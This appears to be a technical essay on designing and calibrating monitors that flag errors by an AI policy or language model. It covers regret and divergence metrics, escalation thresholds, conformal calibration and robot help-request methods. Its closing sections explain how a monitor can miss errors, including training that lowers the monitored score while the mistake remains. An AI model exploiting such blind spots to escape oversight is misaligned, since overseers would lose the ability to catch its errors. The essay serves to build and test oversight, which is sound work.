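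Testing only the final results is a poor substitute for testing individual decisions. *SpecPilot* (2026), which automates the design of speculative decoding systems, reports that rounding can change the target model's choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. Requiring identical output therefore rejects sound systems, but checking only task accuracy misses faulty ones, so *SpecPilot* checks every token statistically.

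### A case for divergence

*JuDi* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a trained judge is unnecessary because the divergence between the two models already shows which tokens matter. It calculates KL(target ‖ draft) at each token and accepts the draft's choice if the result is below a threshold. The larger model's distribution comes first, as the planner's does in prior-visit divergence.

The main comparison is with AutoJudge, which creates its training labels automatically. According to *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026), AutoJudge inserts the draft's token, lets the target finish the answer, and labels the token important if the final answer is no longer equivalent. It leaves harmless substitutions in place before testing the next one, so the labels reflect their combined effect. This is a play-out method, and leaving earlier substitutions in place is useful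 for games too, since several small losses may together change the result.

Such labels can be noisy. Sun and colleagues repeated the labelling four times and found that only 25.4% of tokens were consistently critical. This is a good reason to keep an unsettled class and not to trust a label from one play-out. Labelling one dataset of school maths problems with a 70-billion-parameter model also took more than 2,700 GPU hours.

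On the same maths problems, the divergence test raised the average number of accepted tokens from 10.61 to 17.35 for a pair of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. For a pair with 8 and 70 billion parameters, it raised the average from 13.35 to 30.55 and lowered accuracy by about one point.

Sun and colleagues also compared the methods at similar speeds, which serves much the same purpose as comparing metrics at equal alarm rates. With the smaller pair, divergence gave 81.07% accuracy at 1.26 times the speed of ordinary speculative decoding, and AutoJudge gave 78.40% at 1.27 times. With the larger pair, the methods were about equal. Divergence gave 91.88% at 1.30 times, and AutoJudge gave 92.09% at 1.28 times. On harder maths problems, an AutoJudge classifier trained only on the school problems lost clearly more accuracy than the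 divergence test.

The method returns to the ordinary check whenever the target gives its top token a probability above 0.9, so the result doesn't measure divergence alone. Sun and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, in which a linear judge and the KL divergence both depend on the same differences between the models' outputs. But two tests can use the same differences and still rank states differently, so the measured accuracies are better evidence than the theorem.

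The result may not carry over to tree search. If two phrasings are equally good, a language model will often give both a substantial probability, and the draft model may well do the same, so the divergence is small. But after a long tree search, even a near-tie can have a high divergence, as explained earlier. The analogy with language models is closest for a planner with a short, fixed budget.

They also found that accuracy was 2 to 5 percentage points lower, at similar numbers of accepted tokens, when they averaged the divergence over a whole step of reasoning. They suggest that harmless tokens diluted the signal from the few that mattered. This is probably relevant to any monitor, because averaging divergence over an episode could hide a single serious error in the same way.

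No published work appears to compare top-action mismatch, prior-visit divergence and planner-estimated regret on the same task and labels. The JuDi experiments come closest. They compare divergence with top-k agreement, uncertainty measures and a trained classifier, but they include no regret estimate. The case for regret over the other two metrics therefore rests on the performance-difference lemma and on examples like those above, and a team would have to run its own test to confirm it.

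### Screening first, then estimating regret

The metrics can also work in sequence. Regret takes the most computation, so a metric that takes less can first select the states that need it. Fu and colleagues labelled their tokens this way. They first checked where the two models differed, which excluded about 90% of tokens, so only the rest needed continuations and a judge.

Top-action mismatch is a natural screen for a policy that always plays its top action. If the policy and the planner choose the same action, the regret relative to the planner's choice is zero, so the screen misses no error that the same search could have found. A policy that samples needs another screen, such as divergence or the probability of sampling a different action, because mismatch would miss position C.

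In an invented example, the policy makes real errors in 300 of 10,000 states. A search of 100 simulations in every state takes 1 million simulations and flags 1,500 states, including 270 of the errors. In each flagged state, the planner then runs two searches of 3,200 simulations, one after the policy's action and one after its own. This takes another 9.6 million simulations, compared with 64 million for running both searches in all 10,000 states. If this second stage confirms 90% of the real errors and 5% of the harmless states, it leaves 243 real errors and about 62 false alarms. Precision rises from 18% to 80%, while recall falls from 90% to 81%.

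In hard positions, a 100-simulation search may find fewer than the assumed 90% of errors. In the Go puzzles, a search of that length with the strong network was itself wrong about a quarter of the time. *Spending Thinking Time Wisely* (2022) describes a search that adapts its length to the state. It predicts the final visit distribution and stops once that prediction differs little from the one made after half as many simulations. This would save computation in easy states, though a prediction can stop changing and still be wrong.

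A screen can work without the planner. Fu and colleagues trained a small router network to predict, from the smaller model's outputs alone, which of its tokens would change the reasoning. The router passes only those tokens to the larger model. With the larger model supplying 12.9% of tokens, the system was 4.6 times as accurate as the smaller model alone.

One useful input was the entropy of the smaller model's probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. Fu and colleagues found that it was on average 3.8 times as high for tokens that changed the reasoning as for all others. Sun and colleagues, however, found no significant relationship between entropy and AutoJudge's scores, and accepting tokens by entropy sharply reduced accuracy. The two results may be compatible because both models agreed on most of the tokens in Fu and colleagues' comparison group. Entropy may therefore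 predict whether the models will differ but not whether the difference matters, which would make it reasonable for screening tokens but poor for the final decision.

With any screen, the team should also send a small random share of the unflagged states to the second stage to measure how many errors the screen misses.

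## Setting the threshold for escalation

All three metrics need the planner's answer, so the system must run a search before it has a score to compare with a threshold. If the planner ran at its full budget before every action, the system could play the planner's action, and the policy would save nothing. A team therefore has to decide how much search to run and when to run it, and this determines what an alarm can still change.

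### When to run the planner

The table compares three arrangements for a policy that plays games of 40 moves. A full search of 800 simulations before every move would take 32,000 simulations per game.

| Arrangement | Simulations per game | What an alarm can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| 100 simulations before every move | 4,000 | Using the planner's action, searching longer, asking a person or stopping |
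| 800 simulations on one random move per game | 800 | Pausing, retraining or replacing the policy |
| 12,800 simulations on every move of one finished game in a hundred | 5,120 on average | Undoing reversible actions, correcting records, retraining |

Only the small search can reliably intervene before a bad action, but it may be too short to find the error. The random sample gives a fair estimate of the policy's average regret, which a team needs to judge the policy as a whole. It is a poor safeguard in any single game, because if the policy makes one serious error per game, the sample would include that error in only one game in 40.

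Mixing long and short searches can also take more time than you would expect from the simulation counts. Braun tried giving a quarter of moves 600 visits and the rest 150. Once the short searches had finished, the remaining long ones filled only 86 of the 320 places in each batch sent to the GPU. Saving the sampled states and searching them together later avoids these partly empty batches, if nobody needs the result immediately.

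Review after the fact has no time limit, so it can use much longer searches, and the reviewers already know how each game ended. It suits tasks where someone can undo a mistake, but it can't help once a mistake is irreversible, such as when a robot has dropped a glass.

### Comparing regret with the cost of escalating

The most direct rule is to escalate when the expected regret that escalating would avoid is greater than the penalty for doing so, with both in the same units. Suppose a team decides that interrupting a person is as bad as losing two points per hundred games, or 0.02 points per game. If the policy plays its top action, position B qualifies because escalating avoids a loss of 0.30, but position A doesn't because escalating avoids only 0.01. If the policy samples its actions, the expected regrets in A, B and C are 0.046, 0.23 and 0.28, so all three qualify.

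The regret avoided also depends on who takes over. If a person corrects only 80% of the errors they see, the threshold rises from 0.02 to 0.025. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) uses a simple method of this kind as a baseline. The robot asks for help only when its predicted progress without help is below 0.2 and the predicted outcome of an intervention is above 0.2. The researchers chose both thresholds on validation episodes.

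If the search has already run and escalating just means playing the planner's action, escalation adds almost no overhead. The threshold on estimated regret should still be above zero, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. *Before We Act* (2026) tested several override rules on teams of robots that handle objects together. Choosing the action with the best average estimate overrode the robots' normal policy almost continuously and sharply reduced success. Using a cautious lower estimate without calibrating it still did worse than the normal policy. Two calibrated thresholds did better than the normal policy, and the stricter one did so with a third as many overrides as the other. The error in the regret estimate is a sensible minimum for the threshold.

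Divergence and task loss have different units, so a rule that escalates when expected loss exceeds a limit needs a way to convert divergence into loss. One can group labelled test states by divergence and average the true loss in each group. If states between 0.4 and 0.6 nats lose 0.012 on average and states between 0.6 and 0.8 lose 0.031, a limit of 0.02 puts the threshold at about 0.6 nats. The conversion fails if average loss doesn't rise with divergence.

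### Matching alarms to the reviewers' time

The number of alarms people can review often determines the threshold. If the policy makes 4,000 decisions a day and reviewers can handle 20, the alarm rate has to be 0.5%, so the threshold is the 99.5th percentile of recent scores.

A high percentile depends on very few states. With 2,000 recent scores, the threshold is the tenth-highest, and the alarm rate it produces could plausibly be from 0.24% to 0.85%, or 10 to 34 alarms a day. With 20,000 scores, the range narrows to 16 to 24 alarms a day.

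This rule controls the reviewers' workload but doesn't limit the harm from the policy's errors. If the policy gets worse and someone recomputes the percentile, the number of alarms stays the same while more errors go unreviewed. If the policy becomes nearly perfect, the reviewers still get 20 alarms a day, almost all of them about harmless states.

### Limiting the share of missed errors

A team may instead want to miss at most 5% of harmful states. Suppose it has 199 labelled harmful states, found as described in the previous section. It sorts them by score, takes the tenth-lowest score as its threshold, and raises an alarm for any state that scores at or above it.

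A new harmful state would bring the total from 199 to 200. The monitor would miss it only if its score were among the ten lowest. If the new state is equally likely to have any rank, the chance of that is 10/200, or 5%. In general, with n harmful states and a limit of α on the miss rate, the threshold is the score whose rank from the bottom is α(n + 1), rounded down. This is a simple case of conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive error guarantees from past scores without assuming any particular distribution.

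The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration states. For any one set of 199, the true miss rate will usually be between 2% and 8%.

It also rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the new state comes from the same mix as the old ones, so that their order carries no information. Several common shortcuts break this assumption:

- If reviewers look for harmful states only among past alarms, all the calibration scores are high and the threshold comes out too high.
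- If 199 states come from ten games, they carry much less information than 199 separate games.
- An opponent who searches for the policy's weaknesses will produce a different mix from ordinary play.

If 1% of states are harmful, finding 199 harmful ones requires labeling about 20,000 random states. A 5% limit needs at least 19 harmful states, and with exactly 19, the threshold is their lowest score.

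Sometimes no useful threshold exists. If the planner shares the policy's mistake in ten or more of the 199 states, as in position D, the estimated regret in those states is zero. The tenth-lowest score is then also zero, so the monitor would have to raise an alarm in every state. In that case, the team needs a different metric or an independent evaluator.

### Calibrating while the system runs

The calibration states go out of date as the policy and its environment change, so a system can also keep collecting evidence as it runs. Braun's chess program does this to decide when to resign. Resigning saves search when the game is lost, but if the program could still have drawn or won, the game enters the training data with the wrong result.

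Braun therefore disables resignation in 20% of games, chosen at the start. In these games, the program records when it would have resigned at each of several thresholds from −0.99 to −0.70, where −1 is a certain loss. Both the position's value and the value of its best move have to cross the threshold. The final result then shows whether resigning would have been a mistake.

A threshold is acceptable only if it has at least 100 observations and the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is no more than 2.5%. The threshold can become stricter immediately, but it can loosen by at most 0.01 each time the program publishes a new network. Error estimates still rose above 2.5% at times during the final training run, probably because the network kept changing while the evidence came from earlier games.

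The confidence bound makes the rule much stricter than a plain 2.5% limit on the error rate. By the exact binomial formula, 100 observations without a mistake give an upper bound of 2.95%, and it takes 119 to get below 2.5%. With 1,000 observations, the rule allows 16 mistakes, while the plain limit would allow 25.

To adapt this to escalation, a team can choose some episodes in advance and run the full planner or an independent evaluator in every state of those episodes, regardless of what the small search found. It then counts the harmful states that each candidate threshold would have missed.

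However, the 2.5% limit doesn't carry over. Braun's rule limits the share of resignations that are wrong, and the equivalent here is the share of unflagged states that are harmful. If 1% of states are harmful, a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet a limit of 2.5%. The limit has to be well below the rate of harmful states. Showing that a monitor meets a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 unflagged states, none of them harmful.

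### When harmful states are rare

The rarity of harmful states also affects what share of alarms are real. Suppose 1% of states are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 states, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful states and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real. If harmful states were ten times rarer, the share would be under 2%.

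Whether 15% precision is good enough depends on how much a real error loses compared with asking a person. If an error loses 0.30 and asking loses 0.02, each alarm avoids an average loss of 0.046, more than twice the loss from asking. At 2% precision, each alarm avoids only about 0.005, so the monitor loses more than it saves.

Raising recall hardly helps, since even perfect recall would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 17%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.9% of harmless states would raise that share to 50%. False alarms also accumulate over an episode. If each move had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 87% of 40-move games would contain at least one.

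### Thresholds for robots that ask for help

Robotics researchers have worked on similar switching rules for years, usually with a person or a stronger controller in the planner's place. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, an extension of DAgger, and tested it on a simulated racing car. A second network is trained to predict from the camera image whether the policy's steering would differ from the reference controller's by more than a threshold, and if so, the reference controller drives. The prediction doesn't require querying the reference controller, so the same idea could reduce how often a planner has to run. The reference controller drove less as the policy improved, even though the threshold stayed fixed.

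With a single threshold, control can pass back and forth whenever the score hovers near it. In *LazyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) calculate how much of a supervisor's time this takes. If each change of control takes L units of time and each action takes one, helping ten times for two actions each takes 20L + 20 units, while helping twice for ten actions each takes 4L + 20. Their method therefore uses a second, lower threshold for handing control back. While the supervisor is in control, it compares the robot's proposed action directly with the supervisor's, so it doesn't need to predict the disagreement. With noise also added to the supervisor's actions, the method averaged 60% fewer changes of control than SafeDAgger on three simulated tasks. According to *TubeDAgger* (2025), frequent switching can also make behaviour unstable and lower the quality of the training data.

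Using separate thresholds for taking over and handing back also works with regret. Suppose the estimated regret over six steps is 0.04, 0.06, 0.04, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.008. With a single threshold at 0.05, control switches four times. If the planner takes over above 0.05 and hands back below 0.01, control switches twice. The planner has to keep calculating the regret of the policy's proposed action while it is in control.

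A second paper from 2021, *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues), questions the use of action differences altogether. A large difference may not matter when a gripper moves through free space, while a small one can ruin a grasp. Top-action mismatch has the same weakness. *ThriftyDAgger* instead measures novelty, as the variance among several copies of the policy, and risk, as one minus the estimated chance that the policy will complete the task.

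The user chooses only a budget, such as asking for help in 1% of steps, and the program sets the novelty and risk thresholds at the 99th percentile of each score over the states the policy has visited. Control returns to the robot when its risk is below the median and its action is close to the supervisor's. In a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg, novelty triggered help in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%. Each was near the 1% budget, but the total was almost 2%, so a team that combines several scores should set one budget for all of them together.

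After training, the ThriftyDAgger robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger, though it had also received more supervisor actions during training. In a study where ten people each supervised three robots, ThriftyDAgger interrupted the supervisors 7.9 times on average and the robots completed 9.2 tasks, compared with 22.1 interruptions and 3.0 completed tasks for SafeDAgger.

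Risk in this sense still differs from regret. A position that is lost whatever the policy does has high risk but no regret, and escalating it to a person helps only if they have options the policy lacks.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, update the robot's uncertainty each time the expert provides a label. Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around the robot's action and adjusts its width q:

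q ← q + (γ/p) · (err − α)

Here err is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, α is the acceptable error rate, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of getting a label at that step. Without a label, q stays the same. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and p = 0.1, an error widens the interval by 0.09 and a correct prediction narrows it by 0.01. The width therefore settles where the expert's action falls outside the interval about one time in ten.

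Zhao and colleagues prove that the long-run error rate approaches α for any sequence of data, so the method doesn't need exchangeability. They note, however, that real robot deployments are finite. The robot asks for help when the interval is wider than a limit, which someone still has to choose. When the expert switched from wiping in straight lines to zigzags, the robot asked for help more often than with earlier methods and learned the new behaviour faster.

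Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, also adapt the threshold to the policy. They train a network to give high scores to actions that differ from the expert's. The robot asks for help when the score exceeds the 95th percentile over states it has visited, and the program recomputes this percentile after each demonstration. With about 2,000 steps of expert help in a driving simulator, the policy succeeded in 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. The expert was itself a trained network, so the result doesn't show how people would cope with the requests. The expert also controlled 24% of the training steps, far more than the 5% the percentile might suggest, because a single request can last many steps.

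*RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) samples two actions from the same policy in the same state and measures how much they differ, so it needs no planner or expert to raise the alarm. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these scores on training data, and the robot intervenes only after two consecutive scores above it. If the scores were independent, requiring two in a row would reduce the share of 40-step episodes with a false alarm from 87% to about 9%. In practice, high scores tend to cluster. For one policy, the alarm went off in 78% to 100% of failed runs and 9% to 43% of successful ones, depending on how the researchers had altered the scene.

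Many of these interventions are therefore unnecessary, but each is a single corrective movement, after which the policy resumes control. With them, the success rates of three policies rose from 49.3% to 58.0%, from 70.0% to 73.7% and from 80.2% to 84.6%. These gains reflect the alarm and the correction together. Waiting for a second high score also lets one suspicious action through, which would be unwise where a single action can do lasting damage. And if both samples contain the same mistake, there is no alarm, just as when a policy and its planner share an error.

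### Drift and recalibration

The average score over a random sample of states is worth tracking alongside the threshold for single states, because a change in the average may mean that the threshold no longer fits. Small changes are hard to detect. Suppose average regret doubles from 0.008 to 0.016 between two monthly samples of 400 states, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across states. The difference is only 2.3 standard errors. The team would need 5,000 states each month for a rise from 0.008 to 0.010 to reach two standard errors.

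The team should also keep a fixed set of a few hundred states and rerun the policy and the planner on them at each check. If the scores on this set stay the same while the live average rises, the system is probably meeting different states. If the scores on the fixed set change too, the system itself has changed, for example in its network, search settings or software. A fall in the live average also needs explaining, because the planner may have started to share more of the policy's mistakes.

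The team should recompute the threshold after any change to the network or simulation budget, before relying on the monitor again. Divergence, for example, rises with the simulation budget even when the policy stays the same. The team should also recompute the threshold after changing the exploration constant, the number of parallel simulations, the sampling temperature or the scale of the values.

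Recalibrating means rerunning the metric on the labelled states. Labels from a solver or from finished games stay valid wherever the new policy plays the same action. The team has to relabel the states where the action changed, because a state that was harmful under the old policy may be harmless under the new one, or vice versa. If the policy samples its actions, even a change in probabilities alters the expected loss, but the team can reuse the stored action values.

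Recalibration may not take much data when the threshold is a percentile of ordinary scores. Chen and colleagues calibrate each policy separately, and for one policy the distribution of scores was similar whether they used 5 training runs, 100 or all of them. A threshold based on missed errors needs far more data because it depends on rare harmful states.

### What an absence of alarms supports

Suppose the monitor audits 3,000 independent random states and raises no alarms. If the true alarm rate were r, the probability of no alarms would be (1 − r)^3000, which is 5% when r is about 0.1%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the alarm rate is below about 0.1%. One alarm would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

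A rate of 0.1% may still be too high, because a policy that makes a million decisions a day could be in a state that should trigger an alarm up to 1,000 times a day. If the 3,000 states cover every move in 75 games, they may be closely related, and we can cautiously conclude only that fewer than about 4% of games would contain an alarm.

The bound also applies only to the rate of alarms, so the bound on the rate of harmful states depends on how many of them the monitor catches. If it catches 90%, that bound is about 0.11%. If it catches almost none of one kind, such as positions where the planner shares the policy's mistake, 3,000 states without an alarm provide almost no evidence about how common that kind is. To bound the rate of harmful states directly, an independent evaluator has to label all 3,000.

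An absence of alarms is even weaker evidence if the team trains the policy to lower the monitored metric. Suppose a policy makes 100 harmful errors in 10,000 states and the monitor flags 90 of them. The team retrains the policy on the flagged states, which fixes 80 of those errors but none of the 10 the monitor missed. The policy now makes only 20 errors, but the monitor flags just half of them.

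Training can also lower the score without fixing the error. In position B, suppose training lowers the policy's probability for b1 from 0.70 to 0.50 and raises b2's from 0.25 to 0.45. The divergence at 800 simulations then falls from 0.90 to about 0.50, below the threshold of 0.6 from the earlier example, but the policy still plays b1 and loses 0.30.

Distillation already minimises prior-visit divergence, so some loss of recall is unavoidable. A team can limit the loss by keeping the labelled test states out of training and measuring recall on them again after each round. An evaluator whose scores never enter the training loss also helps. The team can then train on the errors the monitor finds and still check for those it misses.
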